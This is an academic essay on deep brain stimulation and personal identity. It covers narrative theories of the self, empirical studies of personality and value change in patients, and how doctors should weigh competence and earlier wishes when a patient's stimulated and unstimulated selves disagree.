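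The factory supervisor who became manic told a story in which his clinicians were plotting with senior police officers. If that had been true, it would have made sense for him to distrust them and refuse treatment. But there was no plot, so his story fails the reality constraint. The narrative view has an advantage here over Christman's test, because his doctors can reject the story he actually told instead of guessing what he would think if he accepted the facts.

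### How stimulation breaks a story

In a 2010 article on brain stimulation, Schechtman argues that a threat to identity comes from a break in a person's life story, not from the loss of particular traits. The break can be sudden or gradual.

Schechtman's sudden cases come from press reports of early trials for depression, in which some patients' moods changed during the operation itself. Suppose a woman has long understood her life as a struggle with depression and becomes cheerful a minute after the current comes on. Nothing she learned, decided or did in that minute explains her cheerfulness. The only plausible explanation is mechanical, so she would find it hard to see the change as her own doing.

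The slow cases are patients with Parkinson's disease who struggle at home or work after successful surgery. Goddard explains in *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the “Lens of Agency”* that such patients may have planned their lives around being ill, and then have no plan for being better. Their difficulties have no single cause. *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation* (2020) points out that later authors have largely ignored this distinction and treated both kinds of change as direct effects of the current.

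Schechtman proposes a way to repair each kind of break. The woman whose mood lifted in a minute can see that minute as part of a longer story, in which she chose the treatment to get better and succeeded. Patients who face slower changes can work out with their relatives, before the operation, how their lives might continue after it. For example, a woman who has dressed her husband and driven him places for ten years could talk with him about what each of them will do when he no longer needs her help.

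This seems like good advice, but the longer view works best for changes the patient wanted. Schechtman considers a harder example in *Personal Identity and Fractured Selves*, a book in which philosophers and neuroscientists discuss four case studies. Mr. Garrison, a fictional 61-year-old American, agrees to brain stimulation to treat the tremors and severe apathy caused by his Parkinson's disease. He had been a shy, loyal Republican devoted to his job. Afterwards he is outgoing, supports the Democrats, and has quit his job to promote social and political causes.

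Schechtman thinks Mr. Garrison fails a constraint however he explains his new passions. If he admits that the current produced them, he can't explain how his actions come from his own plans and beliefs, so he fails the articulation constraint. If he insists that he developed them himself, he fails the reality constraint.

Françoise Baylis, another philosopher, replies that Mr. Garrison could include his consent to the treatment in his story. Schechtman recommends much the same to other patients. Whether this works for him depends on whether he can say why his causes deserve his time, which the example doesn't specify. If he can, he can explain his present actions, even if he can't say why those reasons didn't move him a year ago. Many people whose politics have gradually changed are in the same position. If he can say only that he has felt like campaigning since the operation, Schechtman's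 verdict is more convincing.

### Stories that other people help to write

Baylis agrees that identity is narrative but thinks Schechtman's account gives other people too small a part. On Baylis's relational account (2013), people form their identities in exchange with others, in a particular body and society. As Goddard explains, this adds an equilibrium constraint, which requires other people to accept a person's story at least minimally.

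Baylis's main example is Helmut Dubiel, a German professor who wrote a memoir of life with Parkinson's disease and brain stimulation. The stimulation left his speech soft and slurred. He could speak clearly if he lowered the current, but then he could hardly move, and when he raised it to walk, he could not make himself heard. Dubiel could go on thinking of himself as a professor, but he also needed students and colleagues to treat him as one. Being able to choose between talking and walking gave him back some of his authority.

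Baylis denies that stimulation in general threatens identity. She argues that there is no fixed self to damage and that every life contains events that change its course. If stimulation were a threat because it changes the story, so would a marriage or an earthquake be. Baylis thinks illness and people's contempt for the disabled do more harm. De Haan and colleagues reply that stimulation could also affect identity, and that an intervention in the brain deserves more attention than an ordinary event. For some patients, though, the illness clearly did break the story. *Identity Theft, Deep Brain Stimulation, and the Primacy of Post-trial Obligations* draws on patients in trials for brain injury and obsessive-compulsive disorder who had lost their identity to their condition and regained it through stimulation.

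Baylis accepts that stimulation threatens identity in one case, when it damages a person's agency so badly that they can no longer meaningfully contribute to authoring their own life. For example, some patients become pathological gamblers after stimulation, and their gambling may come from the current instead of from their own intentions and beliefs.

The exception is sensible, but de Haan and colleagues doubt that the relational account can support it, because the account gives little ground for questioning the story a person tells. The equilibrium constraint doesn't help much, because Baylis allows people whose stories meet resistance to look for different company. A gambler whose family rejects his story could find friends at the casino who accept it and still be unable to stop gambling.

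### Having a story and running one's life

Goddard tries to solve this problem by separating narrative identity from autonomy. A person's story concerns who they are, while autonomy concerns how well they can govern themselves. Following the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Mary Walker, Goddard treats autonomy as a set of skills for working out what one wants, acting on it and judging oneself. People learn these skills from others and also need enough self-trust to rely on their own judgment. Stimulation can damage the skills, as in the gambler's case, or restore them by relieving an illness.

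On this account, someone can have a life story but very little control over their life. Goddard thinks Schechtman misses this possibility because she expects a story to show too much coherence, self-knowledge and identification with its contents. Goddard prefers a looser version that Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera developed in work on schizophrenia. In it, people can include an illness in their story without endorsing what they thought or wanted while ill.

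This is an improvement. A man who gambled away his savings under stimulation can't explain his debts or his divorce without including the episode in his story, but including it doesn't commit him to gambling as one of his values. However, Schechtman originally claimed that having a place in someone's story is enough to make a want theirs, and that can't be right if a want can be in the story without being their own.

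### Patients after brain surgery

Jecker and Ko (2017), in *Is That the Same Person?*, apply narrative identity to brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and to temporal lobectomy, the removal of part of the temporal lobe to stop epileptic seizures. They ask whether the patient is the same person afterward, and argue that a narrative answer can come in degrees and captures what matters to patients in ordinary life.

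One of their patients, Walter, developed compulsions after a lobectomy. *Reclaiming Narrative Identity and Recovery in Psychiatry*, a commentary on their article, notes that Walter and the people around him saw the compulsions as alien to who he was. The commentary also discusses patients who, like Mr. A, face an identity crisis after successful treatment. It recommends that a core part of care be "narrative repair", which means helping patients connect such changes with the rest of their lives.

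That makes sense after a lobectomy, because surgeons can't put back the tissue they removed. If no other treatment works, Walter may have to find a place in his life for compulsions he will never regard as his own. But when a patient has a stimulator, her doctors may be able to reverse the unwanted change.

White (2017), in *Personal Identity and Patient-Centered Medical Decision Making*, objects that narrative identity can't help a patient decide whether to have surgery. The patient wants to know whether he will still be himself afterwards, but several possible outcomes may fit his life story equally well, and any repair to that story begins only after the change. White proposes that the doctor ask the patient which values he has held longest and most deeply, and then consider which side effects might replace them.

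White is only partly right about repair, since Schechtman advises families to start working on the story before the operation. But preparing a story helps people cope with an outcome more than it helps them choose one. A man who dreads becoming indifferent to his children learns more from a doctor who can tell him how often that happens than from being assured that he could make sense of it later.

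### A coherent story that has lost its meaning

A life story can meet both constraints and still lack personal meaning, the significance that events have for the person living through them. Leuenberger argues that stimulation differs from other upheavals more because it can remove this meaning than because it makes the story incoherent.

Dubiel's memoir contains the best example. He had been depressed for a year after his surgery, thinking of countless sorrowful tales. Then someone changed the voltage slightly and reversed the polarity of his electrodes, and the depression lifted within a second. He was so happy that the friends he called thought he had fallen in love. But he also found the ease of the change frightening and "somehow humiliating". The sorrow he had experienced as a response to sad things now looked like a faulty electrical state.

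Dubiel's new account has no gap, since the device caused his depression and a new setting on the device ended it. But it explains his feelings in physical terms instead of through what he believed, intended and cared about, and Leuenberger holds that only the second kind of explanation directly gives events their meaning. Losing meaning can be harmless or even a relief, as when someone realizes that she snapped at a friend because she was hungry and can stop searching for a deeper grievance. The loss is more disturbing when it affects something central, because she may start to wonder whether her love for her husband is only chemistry too.

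Ordinary causes of change usually supply some content. If a book changes a woman's values, what she read helps explain why she has these new values and not others. The actor Michael J. Fox responded to Parkinson's disease by starting a research foundation and writing books, and these choices make sense given who he already was. Electrical stimulation supplies no such content. It also acts quickly, by an obvious mechanism, on a patient who is largely passive. Leuenberger contrasts this with the antidepressant Prozac, which takes three or four weeks to build up an effect. That gives a patient time to notice that life is better than she thought, and to change her outlook partly for that reason.

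A physical cause doesn't always show that a feeling was unfounded, though. A widow's grief may lift for an evening after a few glasses of wine, but she still has reason to grieve. Dubiel had better grounds for giving up his old interpretation, because his depression had begun as a side effect of the treatment. Even so, some of his sadness may have been justified.

Leuenberger's argument matters especially for values, because people treat them as reasons. If Mr. Garrison can explain his politics only by pointing to his electrodes, he has given a cause but not a reason. But Leuenberger thinks a change can regain meaning through the patient's decision to have the treatment and what the patient later builds on the change. After five years of campaigning, Mr. Garrison might have friends he met through the work and people he has promised to help. His politics would then have a place in his life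 that they lacked in the first week, even though their origin would be the same.

### One change, two stories

Ruth is a hypothetical 44-year-old patient who has had obsessive-compulsive disorder since she was 15. Three weeks after her stimulation begins, she checks her doors far less often. She has also started contradicting her manager in meetings and has told her sister she won't host the family dinner this year.

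She could describe this as a side effect. In that version, she has always been considerate and disliked arguments. She had the operation to stop checking doors, and it worked, but it also made her sharp with people, much as a pill might cause a dry mouth.

Or she could say that this is who she was all along. She has always had strong opinions, but she was too frightened to voice them and too busy checking doors to think about much else. She used to lie awake composing the replies she should have given her manager, and now that the fear has gone, she says them out loud.

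The operation, the dates and what Ruth said to her sister are the same in both stories. Both explain her behaviour, so they seem to meet Schechtman's constraints equally well. But her assertiveness is her own only in the second. Real patients differ in the same way. Nine of de Haan and colleagues' interviewees felt that their greater self-expression reflected who they were, while three felt that their new assertiveness did not fit them.

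De Haan and colleagues object that the narrative view gives Ruth no way to choose. To avoid deceiving herself, she needs to know whether the change really expresses who she is, and she can't learn that from a plausible story. They also worry that if clinicians think of Ruth's difficulty as a break in her story, they may help her get used to her sharpness when they should be adjusting the device. P17 could perhaps have learned to see her stronger sexual desire as part of her recovery, but new settings made that unnecessary.

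The best reply is that we can't call Ruth's stories equally good before someone has checked them. If she was like this all along, she should have held these opinions before the operation, and an old diary or a friend she confided in might confirm it. She should also be speaking up mostly about things that already bothered her. If she is just as sharp with a waiter who has done nothing wrong, the side-effect story becomes more likely.

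Her doctors can also check whether she is outspoken only because the fear has gone. Switching the device off would settle little, because her fear and compulsions would probably return along with her silence. Finding a setting that keeps the compulsions away but makes her mild again would be more informative, because it would count against that explanation. If the reality constraint covers facts that people could find out with reasonable effort, as well as those they already know, it gives her team a reason to try other settings before asking her to adapt. The test isn't always possible, since Adrian's compulsions came back at every other setting his team tried.

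On the narrative view, Ruth doesn't have to keep the change either. In the looser version that Goddard favours, her life story can include an episode in which the current made her sharp and her doctors turned the current down.

This answers the worry about settings better than the worry about choosing. Suppose the checks show that stimulation has weakened Ruth's restraint in general, so that she voices opinions she has held for years and also insults people she likes. Anyone telling her story honestly would have to treat the opinions as hers and the insults as a side effect. But her diary might also show that she had long wanted both to speak her mind and to keep the peace, and had never decided which mattered more. Her past then doesn't settle whether her new bluntness is her own. She has to decide for herself which of the two she would stand by on reflection, and her story can then include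 that decision.

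## How often stimulation changes people, and whether it changes their values

Estimates of how often deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes people range from about one patient in five to about two in three. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in the questions researchers asked, and most of the studies are too small to distinguish changes in mood from changes in manners or convictions.

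### What patients and relatives reported

In one of the highest estimates, Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) found that 19 of 29 people with Parkinson's disease felt unfamiliar to themselves after surgery. But someone who has arranged her days around stiffness and medication for ten years may feel this way simply because she can move again. Members of the same team thought their patients' social difficulties came from the effort of returning to family life and work, not directly from a change in personality.

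Lewis and colleagues (2015) found lower rates in Germany, where 6 of 27 patients (22%) noticed a change in themselves. Of the 23 caregivers, 10 (43%) noticed a change in the patient. With groups this small, the gap could partly be chance, but it suggests that the rate depends on whether patients or caregivers are asked.

Pham and colleagues also gave trait questionnaires to their 40 patients, who seemed to overlook impulsiveness that their relatives noticed. According to Wilt and colleagues, the patients scored lower on persistence after surgery, but their scores for novelty-seeking, harm avoidance and cooperativeness stayed about the same.

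In the Australian interviews by Gilbert and colleagues, 8 of 17 patients (47%) felt estranged from themselves to some degree. Another five gave accounts too unclear to classify, so the true number could be higher. The interviews took place one to six years after surgery, and patients had to recall how they had felt about their illness before the operation. Of those who felt estranged, more described an unfamiliar sense of recovered strength or youth than described a loss.

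By contrast, 13 of the 18 Dutch patients whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed felt more themselves, and only one felt less so. This doesn't show that stimulation is less disruptive for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. These patients had wanted to change how they thought and felt, whereas patients with Parkinson's disease mostly wanted to move better. Therapists also sometimes recommended patients who had unusual experiences or were good at describing them. Only 11 of the 18 had responded to the treatment by the time of the interview. At least two of the four who felt unchanged had not responded, so we can learn little from their answers about what happens when stimulation works.

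Figures for particular side effects are somewhat firmer. *Participant perceptions of changes in psychosocial domains* (Merner, Kostick-Quenet and colleagues, 2023) cites rates of 1% to 15% for new or worsened impulse-control problems, such as gambling and hypersexuality, among patients with Parkinson's disease who had deep brain stimulation (DBS).

### Whether the worry was inflated

By 2018, ethicists had written a great deal about deep brain stimulation (DBS) and the self, mostly on the basis of a few patients. In *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen argued that concern about personality change went beyond the evidence. They reviewed 1,535 articles and found only 64 that reported first-hand research on patients. By their count, eight of the 64 gave significant evidence that DBS affects personality, identity, agency, autonomy, authenticity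 or the self, though none of the eight had a control group. Another 43 did not support a direct link.

Gilbert had led the Australian interviews a year earlier, so he was not dismissing the idea that patients can feel estranged. He worried that speculation could frighten people away from a treatment that would help them. According to the review, the studies reporting such changes covered only 168 patients, while about 150,000 people had received DBS.

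This comparison is misleading because, as critics of the review pointed out, nobody had asked the other 149,832 patients. They also noted that if the 47% from Gilbert's own interviews held for everyone, about 70,500 people would have felt estranged. That estimate isn't credible either, because 17 Australians are not a random sample of patients worldwide, but it shows how little one can infer from the 168 patients.

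The critics had other complaints about the counting. The review did not describe the 43 studies that failed to support a link, so readers couldn't tell whether the researchers had asked about changes in the self. A study that measured only tremor, for example, would not have found any. The review also searched for words that philosophers use, so it could easily have missed medical articles that reported hypomania or "adaptation problems" without mentioning identity or authenticity. Its list of studies that reported changes left out both the Australian and the Dutch interviews.

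The dispute extended to how individual quotations should be read. One of Schüpbach's patients said, "I feel like an electric doll." Françoise Baylis, who defends the relational account of identity, cited the remark in discussing threats to agency. Gilbert and colleagues objected that the original article had presented it as describing a change in body image. The critics answered that people act through their bodies, so a change in how someone experiences her body may also affect her sense of agency.

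Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agreed that such changes seem relatively rare, at least outside psychiatry, and that ethicists should say so. But they thought case reports could still be a starting point for ethical analysis, as long as authors admit that these are weak evidence. They also defended writing about treatments before anyone has interviewed the patients. When some of them first discussed stimulation for anorexia nervosa, there were no such interviews, so they reasoned from what researchers knew about the brain circuits involved. For example, they thought that strengthening a patient's control over her compulsions would raise fewer worries about authenticity than changing how she feels.

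In their reply to critics, Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen accepted that unintended changes remain a critical ethical concern and called for better ways to measure them. But they insisted that only valid and replicable data can show whether DBS causes such changes. They added that if patients refuse treatment because of unfounded claims, the researchers who made those claims bear much of the responsibility.

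The review was right that ethicists had little evidence that these changes are common, but it did not show that they are rare. Even if they are rare, how much they matter also depends on how serious they are. Many people would avoid a drug with a 1% risk of blindness but accept one with the same risk of a day's diarrhoea.

### Disease, drugs and recovery

A control group matters because people with Parkinson's disease change even without surgery. Wilt and colleagues cite estimates that 30% to 40% of them have depression or anxiety, and that between 17% and 70% have apathy. In a group of 29 or 40 patients, several would probably lose interest in things or become depressed over a year regardless of treatment. People with the disease also tend to be cautious and avoid novelty, so a patient who becomes more adventurous after surgery may be losing either her restraint or a caution that came with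 the illness.

Schüpbach and colleagues later ran a controlled trial in which patients without stimulation had more psychiatric adverse events than patients with it. This is good evidence against blaming stimulation for every psychiatric problem after surgery. It is weaker evidence about identity, because a patient can feel unfamiliar to herself without having anything a doctor would record as an adverse event. Pugh and colleagues discussed a result of this kind that the review had mentioned. They considered it isolated and advised caution.

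The Dutch patients had cognitive behavioural therapy as well as stimulation, and many still took medication. De Haan and colleagues add that hope and close attention from a specialist team may have contributed to their recovery. They cite a depression trial in which 3 of 15 patients responded to active stimulation, compared with 2 of 14 who had the operation but received no current. Another depression trial did find a difference between real and sham stimulation, so the first result doesn't show that DBS works only as a placebo. But a patient who feels like a new person after surgery could have felt the same with the current off.

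Pugh and colleagues explain when switching the device on and off would help find the cause. If a man becomes irritable whenever the current is on, although it does nothing for his symptoms, and calms down whenever it is off, the current is probably making him irritable directly. If the current relieves his symptoms and his temper stays the same, then symptom relief does not by itself make people irritable.

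Often, however, the relief and the change come and go together, as they probably would in the imaginary case of Ruth, so the on-off test can't separate them. Separating them would require a comparison group of patients who were just as ill at the start and improved just as much without stimulation. Such patients are hard to find because doctors often use DBS only after other treatments have failed.

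It is more practical to try other settings, as Ruth's doctors could. Newer electrodes have segments that let clinicians steer the current. If the irritability comes and goes as the settings change while the tremor stays away, the irritability probably comes from stimulating tissue near the target. If the tremor relief and the irritability always rise and fall together, stimulating the target itself may be causing both.

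Pugh and colleagues doubt that the cause of a change matters much clinically, because patients would have to cope with the change either way and seldom have another effective treatment. That may be true for someone deciding whether to have surgery, but once a change has happened, knowing its cause can help doctors choose between adjusting the device and offering counselling.

### What patients most feared losing

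The best study so far of whether patients lose what they value in themselves is *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), from the Cleveland Clinic. The researchers approached 58 consecutive Parkinson's patients whose doctors had approved them for surgery. Of the 54 eligible patients, 52 took part, and 49 completed all three assessments with a care partner, usually a spouse.

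Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing, which might have been their sense of humour, patience and memory. The patient then marked on a line how strongly they showed each one, and their care partner rated the patient the same way in a separate session. Both rated the same three characteristics again six and twelve months after surgery.

Patients most often named characteristics related to positive emotion, such as friendliness, humour, optimism and confidence. Thinking abilities came next, along with a mixed group of virtues such as integrity, commitment to family and friends, tolerance and faith in God. Fewer patients named self-discipline, kindness or physical abilities.

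On average, both patients and care partners gave higher ratings after surgery than before. In the patients' ratings, 43 of the 147 characteristics changed by at least one standard deviation in the first six months, and 27 of the 49 patients had at least one such change. Of these changes, 38 were increases, in 23 patients, and 5 were decreases, in 4 patients. Care partners reported almost the same numbers, with 37 increases and 5 decreases. Two of the patients' five decreases were in thinking abilities, and the other three were in a physical ability, self-discipline and one of the virtues.

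This design has a big advantage over asking patients afterwards whether they like how they have changed. The patients chose what to measure before stimulation began, so it could not have influenced their choice. If a man feared losing his patience and then became short-tempered, his ratings should fall even if he had come to enjoy losing his temper. The care partner provides a check in case he does not notice the change. The researchers also approached consecutive patients, so they did not select people for having had an unusual experience, which is a common problem with case reports.

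But the ratings measure whether patients still have the characteristics they valued, not whether they still value them. A woman who named her generosity before surgery might rate it just as highly a year later because she still gives money to her nieces out of habit, even though she now privately thinks generous people are fools. Conversely, a man who named his sharp memory might rate it lower because it is failing, but grieve over it because he still values it. To find out what patients value after surgery, researchers would have to ask them to choose three characteristics again and compare the lists.

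The study could also miss unwelcome new traits, such as an interest in gambling. Before surgery, few people would think to name their lack of interest in gambling as something they feared losing. The patients also rated how much they had stayed the same overall since their first symptom. That rating might pick up such a change, but a single mark on a line would not show what had changed.

There was no comparison group either, so the study can't show that stimulation caused the improvements. Patients may have rated themselves low before the operation because they were ill, worried and about to have brain surgery. The researchers found no significant link between higher ratings and better movement, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.26, and concluded that the two were unrelated. But they had planned the study to detect correlations of 0.34 or more, so they could easily have missed a weaker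 link.

Four patients out of 49 is about 8%, but with a group this size the true rate of such losses could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to about 20%. The results may not apply to people who live alone, since the study required a care partner, or to people with psychiatric disorders. The threshold of one standard deviation is statistical, and the researchers acknowledge that it may not match what patients consider important. The study is still reassuring for someone deciding about surgery, because most patients kept what they most feared losing and many felt they had more of it than before.

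### Depression and adaptive stimulation

Thomson, Segrave and colleagues (2023), in *Personal and relational changes following deep brain stimulation for treatment-resistant depression*, interviewed six Australian patients and five caregivers before surgery. They interviewed five of the patients and all the caregivers again at least nine months after stimulation began.

Before his operation, one patient, "Christopher", wondered without prompting whether he might come out of it like Jekyll and Hyde, with different values, and how he and those close to him would cope. Afterwards he said he was definitely back and was the man he had been 20 years earlier. His caregiver mostly agreed but found him a little more self-centred, which she thought could happen to anyone who had been ill for so long. The interviewers did not compare his values item by item, so his account is only weak evidence that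 his values stayed the same. Still, he had considered this risk beforehand and did not report a change in values afterwards.

The other interviews were more mixed. One patient said that the treatment hadn't changed her, but that "little sparks" of her old outgoing self were coming back. Another patient had manic episodes while trying different settings, and told her caregiver that she had sometimes acted out of character. Another caregiver had forgotten what the real "Fiona" was like, and blamed the years of illness rather than the device. Patients who benefited generally felt closer to who they had been before the depression, but still far from who they wanted to be.

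The second group of patients were in American trials of adaptive stimulation, in which a device adjusts the current in response to brain signals. Merner and colleagues interviewed 21 of them before surgery or activation and again about six months after surgery. Eight had Parkinson's disease, five had obsessive-compulsive disorder, four had Tourette syndrome, three had essential tremor and one had dystonia, a disorder of muscle contraction. None regretted the treatment.

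In this group, 17 of the 21 people described what the researchers interpreted as benefits to their personality, such as being more open, more confident or more present. Only 10 described a change in their sense of identity. Six of them felt they had returned to who they were before the disorder, and two felt they were on the way back. The rate of change is therefore 81% or 48%, depending on whether one counts personality or identity.

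One of the other two, the patient with dystonia, said, "Every time I go and get reprogrammed, there's another new me." The last, who had Parkinson's disease, used to be much more driven in business and now took things easier, but didn't know whether this was because of the device or getting older. This is one of the few reports in these studies that might describe a change in values, though he may have cared about business as much as before and had less energy for it.

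The results provide little evidence about adaptive stimulation in particular, because some patients did not yet have the adaptive function at their second interview. That is unfortunate, since a device that changes its own settings could make it harder for patients to tell which moods are their own.

### Whether their values changed

Patients and relatives have reported changes in mood and behavior far more often than changes in convictions. Patients in these studies became happier, more talkative, more impulsive or quicker to anger. Hardly any said they had changed their minds about what is right or what makes life worth living, and many of the Dutch patients said their convictions had stayed the same.

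One explanation is that the current affects mood and restraint more easily than beliefs about what matters. This seems plausible, because those beliefs also depend on memories, arguments and commitments to other people, which a change of voltage leaves mostly intact. But changes in conduct may also be easier to notice. A wife can hear her husband start shouting at waiters, but may not find out for years that he no longer cares about his work.

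Researchers have also seldom looked for such changes. Wilt and colleagues found only one randomized trial that measured personality, using the Big Five traits. Scores for conscientiousness and neuroticism did not change, and there was mixed evidence that extraversion, agreeableness and openness fell. Most of the results they list on goals and values concern whether patients became better able to work, socialize and enjoy their leisure. Many did, but that does not necessarily mean they valued these activities any differently.

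Self-transcendence, which includes spirituality and a sense of being part of something larger, is probably the trait in these questionnaires that comes closest to a conviction. Three studies in the review measured it. Pham and colleagues found that it fell, another study found no change, and the third found either no change or a rise. These results don't support saying that stimulation makes people more or less religious.

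Interview studies have not filled the gap. In *Qualitative studies involving users of clinical neurotechnology*, Starke, Akmazoglu and colleagues (2024) found 36 interview-based and similar studies of people with brain implants and related devices, 26 of them about DBS. Most focused on how usable the technology was, and relatively few on self-perception or identity. Nineteen involved patients with Parkinson's disease, while four involved depression and four obsessive-compulsive disorder, conditions in which doctors deliberately try to change how patients think and feel. More studies have been published over the years, but their average number of participants hasn't increased.

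Researchers could test directly whether stimulation changes patients' values without new technology. Before surgery, they could ask patients what they would choose in situations that reveal what they care about, and why. They could then ask again a year later. For instance, a father might first say that he would turn down a promotion to keep his evenings free for his children. If he later said he would take it, his reasons would help show whether he cares less about his children or is responding to the fact that they are now teenagers and rarely home. Researchers could also ask patients still waiting for surgery the same questions a year apart, to see how often people's answers change without stimulation.

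## When the earlier self, the later self and the family disagree

Even if researchers could show exactly how a patient's values had changed, someone would still have to decide which values to act on. Adults normally decide such things for themselves, but brain stimulation may have altered the judgment a patient would use to assess it. If new settings have made a man reckless, for example, his recklessness may affect whether he thinks they are worth the risk.

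His earlier opinion is not neutral either, because the disease may have affected it. Parkinson's can make people cautious, so he may have been too afraid of change before surgery.

### Why the doctors asked the Dutch patient with the current off

The Dutch patient who had to choose between mania and being bedridden made his choice with the stimulation off, because his doctors considered him competent only in that state. Competence gives a patient authority over treatment. Meier and D'Sa use the example of the law of England and Wales, which requires a patient to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it and communicate a decision. This standard applies to each decision separately, so someone may be competent to consent to a blood test but not to brain surgery.

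This reason does not favour the unstimulated brain as such. Meier and D'Sa imagine Margaret, a 52-year-old woman with epilepsy whose seizures make it hard for her to weigh information when her stimulator is off. Her doctors should ask her while the device is on. If the unstimulated self always had authority, they would have to rely on what she said between seizures with it off.

Glannon argues in *Stimulating brains, altering minds* (2009) that neither depression nor desperation by itself makes someone incompetent, so the Dutch patient could have been competent even if despair drove the choice. He also sees no obvious emotional impairment in this patient. Other people would have chosen differently, and Glannon gives the example of Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but took nothing stronger than aspirin until the very end because he wanted to think clearly. A doctor who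 agreed with Freud would still have had to respect the Dutch patient's decision.

*Authenticity or autonomy?* (Kraemer, 2013) describes the case as a dilemma between autonomy, in the sense of mental competence, and authenticity. On this reading, the patient gave up his competence largely for a life that felt like his own. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* (Richter, 2026) considers this somewhat speculative because it depends on one patient's testimony. A simpler explanation is that he could not bear to spend the rest of his life in bed.

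Still, Kraemer's concern for the stimulated self has some merit, because that self has to live on the ward. Meier and D'Sa also point out that people are most likely to accept the results of a decision if they made it in the state in which they will live with it. This is a good reason to ask the manic man whom he wants to see and how he wants to spend his days, and to notice if he is miserable, but it doesn't justify letting him borrow more money.

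Oddly, he used his autonomy to give up the ability to change his mind. Glannon argues that his doctors therefore had a duty to offer to stop the stimulation later and ask him again. According to *Ethical Considerations* (Horstkötter and de Wert, 2020), the team arranged to switch it off periodically so that he could review his decision. These reviews were especially important because the disease was progressing. In an article with Albert Leentjens, who first reported the case, Horstkötter and de Wert describe how the patient's margin had shrunk as the disease advanced (Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert, 2017), so the options he had compared might have been different a year later.

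Glannon adds that if the patient had competently refused all future reviews, his doctors would have had to respect that too. This seems too strict, because a review might leave him unable to move for some hours, while going without one could commit him to years of a life he no longer wanted.

### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

Philosophers have debated a similar conflict in dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who could no longer follow a book but seemed remarkably happy. He asks what doctors should do if, while still competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she might get after developing dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would probably cure.

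Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are interests in having good experiences, such as enjoying food or music. Critical interests are interests in living a life one considers good, for example by raising one's children well or staying independent. Margo still has pleasures, but she can no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Dworkin therefore thinks her earlier view keeps its authority and her doctors should follow the document.

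The law professor Rebecca Dresser disagrees in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995). She argues that when Margo signed, she could not know what dementia would be like for her, and that she might have changed her mind if she had stayed competent. She adds that many people care less than Dworkin assumes about the overall shape of their lives. Above all, Margo is alive now and enjoys her days, so Dresser thinks doctors should give great weight to Margo's current interests.

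Glannon applies Dworkin's distinction to the Dutch patient and concludes that the patient's experiential interest in relief outweighed his critical interests. But being able to move could also have been a critical interest, if he thought a life in bed would be a bad life for him. In any case, he considered both futures while competent, so Dworkin's argument supports following his decision for the same reason it supports following Margo's document.

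In both cases, a competent person decides for a later self who cannot make the decision. But as Glannon notes, the Dutch patient lost his competence suddenly rather than gradually, and he could regain it. His doctors could switch off the current and ask him what he wanted, while Margo's doctors have only the document she wrote when she was competent.

Reversibility also gives the earlier self a stronger claim to protection. Margo will never recover to regret what happened during her dementia, but the Dutch patient could become lucid at his next review and learn that he had lost his house. Doctors and relatives who kept him from selling it would be protecting someone who might return. Dresser's argument matters here too, because if the patient were terrified on the ward every day, his doctors should bring the next review forward rather than simply point to his earlier choice.

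Dworkin's argument does not apply to a patient who remains competent. Dworkin thinks Margo's earlier wishes have authority because she can no longer judge her own life. The factory supervisor had a mildly elevated mood for nine months before his mania, but nobody reported that he was unable to make decisions during that time. He could apparently still judge his own life, so his earlier self had no similar claim to overrule him.

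People who are not competent to choose their treatment may still have values. In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people with Alzheimer's disease can still care about things they think are worth caring about, although they need help to act on those values. The same could be true in mania. A man who cannot weigh the risks of a stimulator setting may still know why he wants to be at his daughter's wedding.

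### Binding a later self

Some people with bipolar disorder want to use self-binding directives, in which they ask in advance for treatment that they expect to refuse when ill. These are also called "Ulysses contracts", after the hero who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not follow the Sirens. The Dutch patient made roughly the opposite request, asking doctors to let his mania continue.

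Before surgery, the factory supervisor could have agreed to a directive allowing his doctors to bring him in and restore his old settings if his family reported gambling or constant irritability. The doctors might then have been able to act on his family's report before the police stopped him.

According to *Fluctuating capacity and advance decision-making in Bipolar Affective Disorder*, however, such a directive can be enforced only if the patient has lost the capacity to decide about treatment. Someone would have had to assess the supervisor first, which is difficult if a patient will not come in. The directive also could not have settled whether his good mood in the previous nine months was his own, because he probably still had that capacity then.

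Removing this condition so that directives could also bind competent people would be a mistake. If the man who became a hospice volunteer had been horrified before surgery by the idea of seeking out the dying, he might have told his doctors to turn down the current if he ever started doing so. Doctors who followed that instruction would be using his old fears to take away something he now has good reason to value.

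Other people can also influence what a directive contains. In a United Kingdom survey analysed in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, one respondent expected a psychiatrist to press for hospital treatment during mania, although the respondent's most destructive behaviour came with severe depression. A patient awaiting brain surgery could face similar pressure from a spouse who wants "becoming argumentative" on the list of warning signs. *Fluctuating capacity* acknowledges the risk of undue influence but argues against rejecting directives altogether, because some patients find not having the option restrictive.

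### Switching the device off and asking

Meier and D'Sa want doctors to make much more use of the fact that stimulation is reversible. If a patient with a stimulator seems unable to make a medical decision, doctors should switch the device off, or on if it is already off, at least once and see whether the ability returns. If the patient is competent, doctors should offer to ask again with the device in the other state. They cannot insist, because a competent patient may refuse to have the settings changed.

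The second use is harder, because a patient may be competent in both states and give different answers. Meier and D'Sa imagine a woman with Parkinson's disease who develops bowel cancer. She can have a simpler operation that would make her more comfortable but leave the cancer in place, or a more demanding one intended to remove it. She understands the options equally well with her stimulator on or off. When it is on, her mood is low, and she thinks the risks and long recovery of the more demanding operation would be too much for her. When it is off, she feels better and is more confident about that operation.

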